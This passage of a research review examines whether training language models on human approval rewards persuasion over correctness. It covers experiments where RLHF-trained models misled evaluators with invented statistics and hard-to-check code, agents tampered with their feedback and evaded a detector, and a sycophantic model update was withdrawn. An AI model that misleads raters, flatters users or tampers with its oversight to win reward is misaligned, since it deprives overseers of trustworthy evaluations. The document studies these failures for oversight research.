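A comparison group of ten people did the same research without AI help. Their average accuracy was also 0.73, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 in the groups that had read GPT-4's answers. Scores in those groups clustered just below the model's own 0.75. Two of the ten people without AI help scored 0.90 and 0.88, higher than any of the 106 people who had read GPT-4's answers, and two scored 0.50 and 0.58, lower than nearly all of them.

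Ten people are too few to settle much, but the contrast illustrates how two sets of labels can be similarly accurate without being equally useful for checking a model. A participant who copied every answer from the model would have scored 0.75 and told the developer nothing new. If the ten people's mistakes were unrelated to the model's, one person's agreement with the model would have given a likelihood ratio of 2.7 (0.73 divided by 0.27) in favour of its answer.

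### A wider range of tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) extended the question to nine sources of test items, including graduate-level science, fact-finding, long stories from *QuALITY*, and the detection of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. On the items where the model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident, some raters saw its two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each, and others saw neither.

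The model got 46 of the 122 low-confidence items right. On those 46, the two suggestions raised human accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 it got wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that was not significant. On the story questions, of which there were only 16, human accuracy rose from 35% to 54%. Xu and colleagues note that a suggestion can reduce a long text to one specific hypothesis that the reader can check.

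Xu and colleagues call the asymmetry over-reliance. Under the stricter definition used above it isn't, because raters did no worse with the suggestions than without them where the model was wrong. They failed to gain anything much, which is a different fault. There are a few reasons why the fact-checkers' large losses might not have recurred:

- Unaided accuracy on these items was only 19.3%, so there was far less to lose.
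- Raters saw two candidate answers, and the second could be correct when the first was wrong. (They tended to fix on the first and discount the second, even so.)
- Raters in the "unaided" group were free to use the internet and other AI tools, provided they did not rely on AI alone. Some of the baseline may already contain the influence of a model.

Raters adopted one of the model's suggestions 61% of the time on items the model got wrong and 77% of the time on items it got right. The 61% is hard to interpret because many items had more than two options or asked for free text, and some raters would have given the same wrong answer without seeing any suggestion. The study also cannot separate the effect of the suggested answers from that of their explanations, because every rater who saw the answers also saw the explanations.

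### How much of the effect is the verdict

A rater who learns the model's verdict may defer to it without weighing any reasons. If that explains most of the shift in judgement, hiding the argument but still showing the verdict would do little to reduce it. Two of the studies include a group that saw only a verdict, and another kept the proposed answer the same while adding the explanation.

In the first wave of assisted fact-checking, raters who saw only the model's overall verdict did somewhat worse than unaided raters when that verdict was wrong. The difference was not statistically significant, though it may have come close. Jain and colleagues estimate that assistance cut the odds of a correct label by between 16% and 29% across this group and those that saw reasoning but no stated verdict. Seeing the verdict with the quotations and reasoning cut the odds by 54%. This suggests that the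 verdict and the case for it mislead raters more together than either does alone. However, Jain and colleagues did not report a direct test between these versions on the wrongly rated sentences, and the gap between a significant result and one that just misses can easily be noise. Adding only a confidence score to the bare verdict was enough to make the loss significant.

A study from the MIT Media Lab, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), separates the two more directly. People rated the truth of 20 statements on a scale from 1 to 5, then saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their ratings. Some people saw only a verdict, such as "This is false". Others saw the same verdict followed by "because" and an explanation from GPT-3, an older language model. Some of the feedback was honest and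 some was deliberately wrong.

For news headlines, a false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so the explanation accounts for about 30% of the total shift in both cases. The shifts appear to be measured against people who received an honest verdict, since the regression distinguishes only between honest and deceptive feedback. The proportions might be different against a group that received no feedback.

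The verdict and the explanation also seem to work differently. People who said they trusted AI systems more were more easily misled by a bare verdict, but their trust made no detectable difference to the extra effect of the explanation. Danry and colleagues broke each explanation into premises and a conclusion, and found that people gave less credence to explanations whose conclusion did not follow from the premises. Readers could evidently catch some faults, but a valid argument from a false premise is harder to fault without looking anything up.

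Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did. Someone who already believes a true headline can't move much further towards believing it, whereas a deceptive explanation has room to shift the rating across most of the scale. The result therefore doesn't show that falsehood is naturally more persuasive.

An earlier experiment shows how small the argument's own effect can be. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) picked out a wrong but tempting option for each of 500 common-sense questions. Raters scored how convincing that option was, read a model's argument that it was correct, and scored it again. They saw the option both times, so the change in score reflects the explanation. On a five-point scale, the average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from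 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's, and from 3.74 to 3.84 with ChatGPT's.

All three increases were statistically significant, but two were tiny. GPT-4's larger effect is less clear than it seems, because raters in its group began with much lower scores for what should have been the same options and still finished with the lowest average of the three. The models had instructions to "convince the audience" that the wrong option was "definitely correct", and not to admit that any other was possible. Models in ordinary use don't usually have such instructions. Some of the wrong options were also nearly right. One question was about what the government sometimes has too much of. The official answer is "control", but the model had to argue for "trouble".

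Ajwani and colleagues tested only wrong answers, so their result can't show whether raters became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Good explanations might have raised the scores of correct answers by more. The result is mainly of historical interest as evidence about today's labels.

### Do results from older models understate the effect?

The MIT study used explanations written by GPT-3, and Ajwani and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues used models from 2023. Several of the failures that helped people resist those models should be less common in later ones. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions, which helped many of their successful participants, won't work against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently. They also cite experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which a model argued for an answer the researchers had assigned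 it. Judges agreed more often with stronger models and became less accurate.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Given these results, the tenth of a point that ChatGPT's explanations gained in 2024 offers little reassurance about current systems. But persuading people to donate is a different task from persuading a fact-checker who can open the source to accept a false sentence.

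The labelling studies show no clear trend across model generations. Suggestions from GPT-5-mini, the newest model tested, did not reduce raters' accuracy where the model was wrong, while the older Gemini assistant's reasoning did. But the two experiments also differed in their tasks, the raters' unaided skill and the number of answers shown, among other things, so the comparison is not evidence about the models. A useful test would give the same raters the same kinds of items, with wrong answers from several generations of models and each model's own defence of its answers.

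Better models also make fewer mistakes, which can hide a growing problem. Suppose raters approve 86% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones, as in the third row of the fact-checking table. If the model is right 60% of the time, they label about 70% of its answers correctly. If it is right 95% of the time, they label about 84% correctly, even though they still approve 55% of its wrong answers.

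## Why training on these labels can reward persuasion

The experiments so far measured how arguments affected raters, without training the models on the raters' responses. Training on labels that raters give after reading the model's arguments also changes the arguments. Each approval makes similar outputs more likely, whether the rater approved because the answer was right or because the argument for it was persuasive.

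### A model that chooses its side

Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, described a training scheme that isolates this incentive. It involves a question with two possible answers, a capable model that may be dishonest, and an evaluator who knows less than the model:

1. The model picks a side.
2. It writes a justification for that side.
3. The evaluator reads both and states how likely the side is to be correct. That probability is the model's reward.

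In ordinary consultancy, a common baseline in experiments on AI debate, the model defends a randomly assigned side. In open consultancy, the model can choose the side that earns more reward, and correctness affects the reward only through what the evaluator believes. After training, the developer takes the side the model chooses as the answer.

Roger meant this as a recommendation. The best case for the correct side has some convincingness c_c, and the best case for the incorrect side has convincingness c_i. A model that knows both and has learned to maximise its reward will pick the correct side if and only if c_c is greater than c_i. So if the truth is easier to argue for, training pushes even a scheming model towards the correct side.

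Arguing for the truth can have a very small advantage. In one of Roger's toy examples, the evaluator judges quotations from long texts but reads only Spanish. A Spanish quotation for the correct side makes him certain, and a quotation in any other language leaves him at 50%. Suppose that one quotation in 20 is in Spanish (the number is ours), and that Spanish quotations never convince him of the wrong side. Arguing for the correct side then earns an average reward of 0.525, and arguing for the wrong side earns at most 0.5. A model that doesn't know which language he reads does best by always arguing for the truth. But over a long run of rewards, the model could learn which texts he can read. It would then gain nothing by arguing for the truth on the other 19 in 20.

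Akbir Khan, who led some of the debate experiments mentioned earlier, objected that there is no reason to expect c_c to exceed c_i when a non-expert hears only one side. He said he could write plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either one. In a debate, she would see both and have to choose. Roger replied that it isn't clear when this starts to matter or for which tasks, and that experiments would have to settle it.

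Few experiments with this name address whether training on these labels rewards persuasion. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) let a model choose its side but, as Recchia and colleagues note, did not necessarily train it to be convincing. Recchia and colleagues didn't either. Roger commented that such results leave open whether a model rewarded in training for convincing people would still do best by arguing for the side it believes.

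### A worked example

Suppose that half of a model's outputs are correct. Independently of that, half of them come with a plain argument and half with a strong one. Raters approve them at these invented rates:

| | Plain argument | Strong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answer | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The developer samples many outputs, keeps those that raters approve, and trains the model to produce each kind of output in the proportion that remains. Each kind's new share is its old share multiplied by its approval rate and divided by the average approval rate, which starts at 0.65. Strongly argued correct outputs go from 25% to 25% × 0.90 / 0.65, or about 35%. Plainly argued correct outputs and strongly argued wrong ones each rise to 27%, and plainly argued wrong ones fall to 12%. Now 62% of outputs are correct and 62% are strongly argued.

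After five rounds of training, both figures reach 82%. The model is considerably better, but the training has rewarded strong argument exactly as much as correctness. A model that gives a wrong answer with a plain argument can raise its approval from 0.30 to 0.70 either by getting the answer right or by arguing more strongly for the wrong one.

If the raters label answers without reading the model's arguments, they approve 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, however strong the argument is. The share of answers that are correct then rises to 70% after one round and 99% after five, while the share that are strongly argued stays at 50%.

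The outcome is different again if raters can check the strong arguments. Suppose they approve 95% of correct answers that come with a strong argument and 20% of wrong ones, and the rates for plain arguments stay the same.

| Labels | Correct after one round | Correct after five | Strongly argued after one round | Strongly argued after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 70% | 99% | 50% | 50% |
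| Exposed, strong arguments uncheckable | 62% | 82% | 62% | 82% |
| Exposed, strong arguments checkable | 77% | 99.7% | 53% | 82% |

Labels given after reading checkable arguments do slightly better here than blind labels. The share of strongly argued outputs ends up almost the same in the last two rows, but in the last row strong arguments spread because they accompany correct answers. A developer who notices that training has made a model more persuasive therefore can't tell from that alone whether anything has gone wrong.

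Training also raises the raters' false positive rate in the uncheckable case, even though they treat each kind of output as they did before. After five rounds, nearly all the remaining wrong outputs are strongly argued, so raters approve 69% of wrong outputs, up from 50% before training. The likelihood ratio for their approval drops from 1.6 to about 1.2. A false positive rate measured before training is therefore out of date afterwards.

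### What the example assumes

The example satisfies Roger's condition because the strong case for a correct answer wins more approval than the strong case for a wrong one. Under some generous assumptions, enough rounds would leave only correct outputs.

One assumption is that the model can produce all four kinds of output for every question. On a hard question, it may be able to defend the wrong answer well but the right one only plainly, perhaps because it has found the misleading passage and not the decisive one. Both outputs then win approval 70% of the time, so training will not favour the right answer, however many rounds it runs. If the strong wrong output won 75%, its share would rise from 50% to 59% in five rounds and keep rising. Blind labels would still favour the right answer on this question by 70 to 30.

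The example also assumes that the persuasiveness of strong arguments is fixed, but reinforcement learning can find more persuasive ones. Suppose the model learns to defend wrong answers as effectively as right ones, so that raters approve 90% of strongly argued outputs of either kind. Starting again from equal shares, the share of correct outputs rises to 59% after two rounds and then falls back towards 50%. Approval rises throughout, from 70% towards 90%. Training at first mostly removes plainly argued wrong answers, then mostly replaces plain arguments with strong ones. Roger lists this kind of persuasiveness among the conditions under which both open consultancy and debate fail.

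In RLHF, the reward model scores most outputs in place of the raters. If raters approved strongly argued outputs more often, it will tend to give such outputs higher scores, even though it can't be persuaded the way a person can. It may not reproduce the raters' approval rates on arguments unlike any they saw, a possibility the example leaves out.

Roger considers ordinary RLHF close to open consultancy, with two differences. First, the reward model usually scores other qualities besides convincingness. Second, it may have learned true answers from its own training data, so it can give a low score to a convincing error that a rater would have accepted. This knowledge helps least on questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

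### Measuring the advantage of being right

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed a way to measure how far a procedure favours truth-telling over deception. For a question with a known answer, a model argues for the correct option, and the judge states a probability for it, p_true. In a separate run, the model argues for the wrong option, and the judge states a probability for that one, p_false. The agent score difference is

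log p_true − log p_false

The two probabilities don't have to add up to one, because the judge reads different arguments in the two runs. If she gives a truthful model 0.8 and a lying one 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. The model gets the same reward for lying as for telling the truth when this difference is zero, and more for lying when it is negative.

If approval rates stand in for these probabilities, the difference for strongly argued outputs in the worked example is 0.25, compared with 0.85 with blind labels and 1.56 with checkable arguments. Each figure is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give a formula for how often a model will choose the true side, with a setting for how strongly it responds to reward. With the right setting, the formula is the same as k rounds of reweighting between two outputs that start equally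 common. If a model argues strongly for everything, five rounds at a difference of 0.25 raise its accuracy from 50% to 78%.

Judges' accuracy, which most debate experiments report, can't replace this measure, because a judge who believes whatever the model argues can still be accurate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when it could choose which answer to defend, argued for the correct one on more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so such a judge would be over 90% accurate on them. But her p_true and p_false would both be 1, so the difference would be zero, and a model trained on her judgements would have no reason to stay honest. Roger sees the same danger in training the evaluator alongside the model. An evaluator who learns that the model usually picks the right side may end up always trusting it, after which every answer earns the full reward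 and training stops. He recommends that she score each case as if the side had been picked at random.

In a small trial on 100 of these problems, stronger models argued before a weaker one, GPT-4o-mini. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version of the measure based on Brier scores, which runs from −2 to 2:

| What the judge had | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.24 |
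| One argument for one side | 1.23 |
| A conversation with a model arguing one side | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| A debate between two models | 1.37 to 1.42 |

The paper treats the single argument as a simplified form of RLHF. Reading one argument gave the truth no more advantage than the judge's unaided opinion did, and letting the judge question the model removed most of that advantage. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that raters can protect themselves by asking questions. However, the judge was a language model working on school mathematics, which it could evidently do quite well alone, and the wrong arguments came from models instructed to make them. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how large the effect would be in people.

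### A rational judge who knows the strategy

Human raters may underestimate how selective an argument is, but persuasion can work even when they don't. Economists have shown that it can sway a judge who makes no reasoning mistakes and knows exactly what the other side is doing.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance which tests to order and whom to subpoena, and must report the outcome honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

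The judge acquits everybody if there is no investigation, and convicts the guilty 30% if an investigation always reveals the truth. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best design produces an incriminating result for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of those 60 are guilty, so the judge is indifferent between the two verdicts, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty. A slightly more informative design would give her a strict reason to convict when the result is incriminating.

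Her reasoning is correct in every case. She acquits 40 innocent people and convicts 30 guilty ones, so she is right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. The investigation gives her real information, but the prosecutor designed it so that only he benefits.

Approving an answer corresponds to convicting a defendant, and correct answers correspond to guilty defendants. Suppose a model can get only 30% of a set of hard questions right. It gets the most approvals by arguing well for all of its correct answers and for as many wrong ones as it can while a rational rater would still approve. A developer who counted approvals would report 60% accuracy.

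The judge in the example has some advantages over a real rater. She knows the prosecutor's policy, and he can't conceal or distort a result once he has it. A real rater rarely knows how a model selects its quotations, and the model can leave out whatever weakens its case. A rational judge also never does worse on average than she would by ignoring the evidence, whereas many raters in the fact-checking study did do worse. But the prosecutor can't change how many defendants are guilty, while a model in training can often raise its approval by getting more answers right. The comparison therefore fits best when the model has reached the limit of what it can answer correctly.

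*The Compliance Gap*, a 2026 preprint, takes the analogy further by describing RLHF as the process that turns a model's text into a signal like the prosecutor's. That is a plausible description of the incentive, but it doesn't show that actual training comes close to the optimal design.

A misaligned sender can still leave the receiver better informed. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a receiver who tries to guess as many digits as she can in a string of zeros and ones, while an AI that knows the string wants her to guess "one" as often as possible. Among the signalling policies that are best for the AI, even the one that helps the receiver most gives her at most 1.5 times as many correct guesses as she would get from her prior knowledge alone. If the digits are independent of each other, she gains nothing, just as the judge with a single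 question gains nothing.

### Separating the feedback from the action

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied a related problem, in which an agent interferes with the channel that delivers its feedback. Ordinarily, an agent acts and then receives feedback on that action. If the action corrupts the feedback, say by pressing a button that adds points to the score, training reinforces the action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a solution for some cases.

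Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy and carries out one of them. The supervisor gives an approval score to the other action, called the query, and training uses only that score. If the executed action raises the score, training credits the increase to the query, whichever action that happened to be.

With k for the query, δ(k) for the supervisor's true approval of it, c for the corruption and π for the policy, the average update is

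E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)]

The symbol ∇log π(k) stands for the change in the model's settings that would make k more probable. The second term splits into a product because the two actions are independent. Its last factor is zero because probabilities add up to one, so the policy can't make everything more probable at once. The corruption therefore drops out on average.

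Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The simulation stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agents could push. A standard agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. Most of the reduction came from training an agent on approval of its own actions, one step at a time, which lowered the rate to 18%. Adding decoupling lowered it to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that couldn't reach its feedback. The approval came from a trained network, not people.

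They also tried using a detector to penalise tampering. The detector worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it, but an agent trained with the penalty learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered without being detected in 46% of episodes. A developer who uses an imperfect detector to penalise misleading arguments might likewise end up with a model that makes the misleading arguments the detector misses.

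Decoupling doesn't work in the same way for arguments, because an argument takes effect when the rater reads it, and she has to read it before she can say whether she approves. Uesato and colleagues explain their idea through a supervisor who reads a text description of each proposed action before the agent carries it out. The supervisor can read about a button press before the button is pressed, but a complete description of an argument includes the argument itself, so reading the description has the same effect on her as reading the output.

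In the equation, the corruption now depends on the query, so the second term becomes E[c(k) ∇log π(k)]. This term doesn't split into a product and is generally not zero, so it makes persuasive outputs more probable. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They call an action self-aggrandizing if it raises the feedback on queries about that action, and they suspect that their guarantee might still hold if such actions are rare enough. But arguments are common in language model outputs, and in the worked example half of them are strong from the start.

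A developer could instead keep the exposed feedback and try to correct it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) addresses the risk that evaluators who can't fully understand an AI's behaviour will reward what they wrongly believe is good. It models their beliefs mathematically and uses that model to infer the behaviour's true value from the feedback, though the feedback can't resolve all ambiguity. To correct exposed labels this way, the developer would need to know what each argument led the rater to believe, which is hard to establish without gold labels.

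### Influenceable and riggable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general test of whether a feedback process can be manipulated. It considers an agent that must learn what its reward should be while acting to maximise it. In the paper's example, a child aims for whichever career the first parent it asks recommends. A banker's career would bring 10 points and a doctor's 1.

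The learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the right reward and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. For example, suppose a child asks one parent which career to pursue. If both parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable because it makes no difference whom the child asks. The process is riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward it can expect to learn, and unriggable if they can't. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

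Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded for losing instead. Either way, there is an even chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

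Riggable processes lead to odder behaviour. If the child loses a point for asking the mother, whichever career is right, it will still ask her. It then finishes with 9 points by the banker's standard, whereas asking the father would leave it with 1 by the doctor's. In a simulation where both parents would have said "doctor", an agent learned not to ask at all. Until it asked, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it went straight for the banker's money. Similarly, a model benefits from the rater's ignorance when it leaves out the page that would settle a question.

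By this definition, exposed labelling is riggable. In the worked example, a wrong answer's expected approval is 0.30 or 0.70, depending on which argument the model writes. Labelling with checkable arguments is riggable too, because the argument lowers expected approval from 0.30 to 0.20 for a wrong answer and raises it from 0.70 to 0.95 for a correct one. In that case, the model's influence makes the labels more accurate, so a riggable process isn't always bad. A developer also needs to know whether arguments make the labels more or less accurate.

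Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any such process uninfluenceable. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody will write on a note an hour from now, it can write the note itself. If it is told to maximise the reward that somebody would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by forging the note. A blind label comes fairly close to this for a single item, since it records what the rater thinks of an answer when the model hasn't argued for it. But a blind rater can be wrong, whereas the mother's answer in the simulations was correct by definition. If the rater approves 30% of wrong answers, training will reward those answers too.

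## What happened when such labels were used in training and testing

If the worked example is right, training on exposed labels can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues, whose study supplied the Belphin question, looked for this effect by training language models with a standard form of RLHF and testing whether people could still tell right outputs from wrong ones. The results were alarming, but critics later found serious problems with the training setup.

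### Training on stories and programs

Wen and colleagues distinguish between the automatic reward, human ratings and correctness. Training directly raises only the automatic reward. They expected human ratings to rise with it, because the automatic reward imitates human judgement and inherits its weaknesses, but thought correctness might hardly change. They call higher ratings without a matching gain in correctness "U-Sophistry", with U for unintended, to distinguish it from experiments in which researchers instruct or train a model to deceive.

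For the story questions, Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. The first reward model, which they call task-specific, had learned from about 8,500 human judgements of answers and arguments on questions of this kind. The second, which they call general, had learned from about 38,700 votes by visitors to Arena.

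They also trained a small coding model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, to solve programming problems. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how their evaluators worked and wrote a rule to match. The evaluators usually ran two or three simple tests, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of each problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average. The rule's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.59, which was close to the correlation between different people's ratings (0.63) and higher than the correlation between human ratings and true correctness (0.49).

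Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the story answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. Wen and colleagues had started with 45 people for the stories and dropped those who did worst in a trial round, particularly anyone who blindly agreed with the model. Those who remained were probably harder to mislead than ordinary raters. In each task, the evaluators judged outputs that the model produced for 250 questions before and after training, and nobody saw the same question twice.

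| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. After training with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong about 58.5% of the story answers, so they would have done better by tossing a coin. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which keeps the comparison fair. (It also explains why the two story runs have different starting rates, although they began from the same model.)

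Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the run, made more errors after the model was trained than before, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the increase. The evaluators also tried at least as hard after training. The story evaluators used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

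Before training, the flaws in the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to spot. One argument began by defending option A and ended by defending option B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more plausible. On a question about free access to research journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

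The programs came with no argument, but they changed in a similar way. They became harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one pair of wrong programs, the version written after training passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version, but only the later program passed all of the evaluator's own tests.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. The models then gave more correct outputs, and the false positive rate rose much less. On the stories, evaluators often marked themselves unsure, because this reward did not improve the explanations. These results are close to what the worked example predicts for blind labels, which reward the answer regardless of how well the model argues for it.

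Faulty programs written by the trained models were also hard to detect automatically. A detector that uses a model's internal activity can identify faulty programs almost perfectly when researchers have deliberately trained the model to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this work and described what they found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post that appeared online in December 2025 and then at the ICLR 2026 conference. When they reran the story training with the general reward model, the reward went up and accuracy went slightly down, as in the original work. But the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the published starting model, which had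 not yet been through RLHF, answered B to 88.5% of the questions.

The cause seemed to be that the model hadn't seen the full stories. They average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training code cut each one off after 482. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, without any of the story. The model could therefore usually only guess, and the reward model had no way to penalise a wrong guess.

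An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the story. But it describes the trained model's inputs the same way, even though that model received the opening of each story, so readers had little reason to notice the omission.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the story training. They gave both models the full story, which required switching to Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that can take in much longer texts. They had the model reason before it answered, whereas the original answered first and then argued. They also told the reward model to judge whether the answer was correct and to distrust any quotation that did not match the story word for word.

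With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it fell slightly, from about 52% to 50%. Training curves in the appendix instead show a rise from 36% to 70%. The questions had two options, so a starting score well below 50% suggests that some answers were unfinished, and part of that gain may have come from learning to finish them. Either way, the model learned from the repaired training to answer correctly far more often than chance.

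### What the repairs left untested

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody measured how often people would approve the repaired model's wrong answers. It was still wrong on 28% of the questions. They reason that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can learn to exploit people, and they found no such exploitation after the repairs. But they count it as exploitation only if the reward rises while accuracy falls. In the worked example, the raters' false positive rate rose from 50% to 69% even though accuracy rose from 50% to 82%, so a developer who watched only reward and accuracy would have missed the problem.

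Another run kept the newer model and the new prompts but again cut the story short for the model and withheld it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, far below that of the fully repaired run. This gap is good evidence that access to the story produced most of the gain.

This run is less clear evidence about misleading arguments. Accuracy no longer fell, so by the critics' definition the exploitation had already gone, but they can't say whether the newer model or the new prompts removed it, because they changed both at once. The reward also rose with little improvement in correctness, so the reward model must have been rewarding something else. That looks a lot like the original result, in which accuracy had barely moved either. Further tests would have been expensive, since each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

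The critics also didn't retrain a model with the task-specific reward model. They expect the same problem there, because that reward model was also trained without the stories. The people whose judgements it imitated couldn't read the whole story either, but they saw which quotations a program had checked against the text.

The critique weakens the programming result the least. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain on this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect.

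Wen's team replied that they restricted the reward model deliberately to imitate flawed supervision, since people with little time can't check a long article for every answer either. They added that widely used training software commonly cuts long inputs, even if the largest laboratories can afford to avoid it. They still call the effect unintended because they neither told the model to deceive nor set out to reward deception, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree. The critics answer that the paper never mentioned these restrictions and presented its method as ordinary RLHF, in which a developer would treat them as bugs.

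The critics have the better case on that point. The story experiment can't show how often or how strongly ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, because a developer who gave the reward model the story would probably get a quite different result. Testing the repaired model's arguments on people would settle most of the dispute, but we know of no later study that has done so.

The human results are harder to dismiss, however the model learned to write those arguments. The evaluators could read the full story and were offered a bonus for being right, but they still approved far more wrong answers than before. The model was trained against a judge that couldn't check its arguments, and those arguments also persuaded people who could check them but had only three minutes.

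### A judge can reward only what it can see

A rater or reward model that sees only the argument has to base its reward on the argument alone. Suppose such a judge approves 90% of strongly argued outputs and 50% of plainly argued ones, whether or not the answer is right. After five rounds of the reweighting used in the worked example, 95% of the outputs are strongly argued and half of them are still wrong. General knowledge can help a judge in some subjects, but not with the plot of an unfamiliar story.

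Human raters can easily end up in the same position. Someone who rates a summary without reading the document, or an answer about a contract without seeing the contract, can judge only how the text reads. A developer can check for this problem before training by asking whether raters are shown the material that would settle the question. The reward model needs the same material. If raters read the story and the reward model doesn't, it can learn only which kinds of argument tended to accompany their approval.

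Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and write that it has already happened in deployed products. But in those cases the feedback came from users, not paid annotators. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 for being sycophantic, and partly blamed a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users click when a reply pleases or annoys them, and nobody has asked them to check it. Annotators have instructions and can receive the source material, so a developer has more ways to improve their labels.

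### Training on changes of opinion

Persuasion was a side effect in that experiment, but other researchers have deliberately trained models to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive. In these experiments, 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

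Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making the models more persuasive. First, they trained a model to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, which made no significant difference. Second, they used 56,283 further conversations to train a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, which predicted how much each reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

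For open models, selecting replies in this way added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. A small model with 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain for commercial models was only 0.6 points on top of 9.8, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar to offer much choice. The reward model only chose between replies, and full reinforcement learning, which would train the model that writes them, might produce larger gains.

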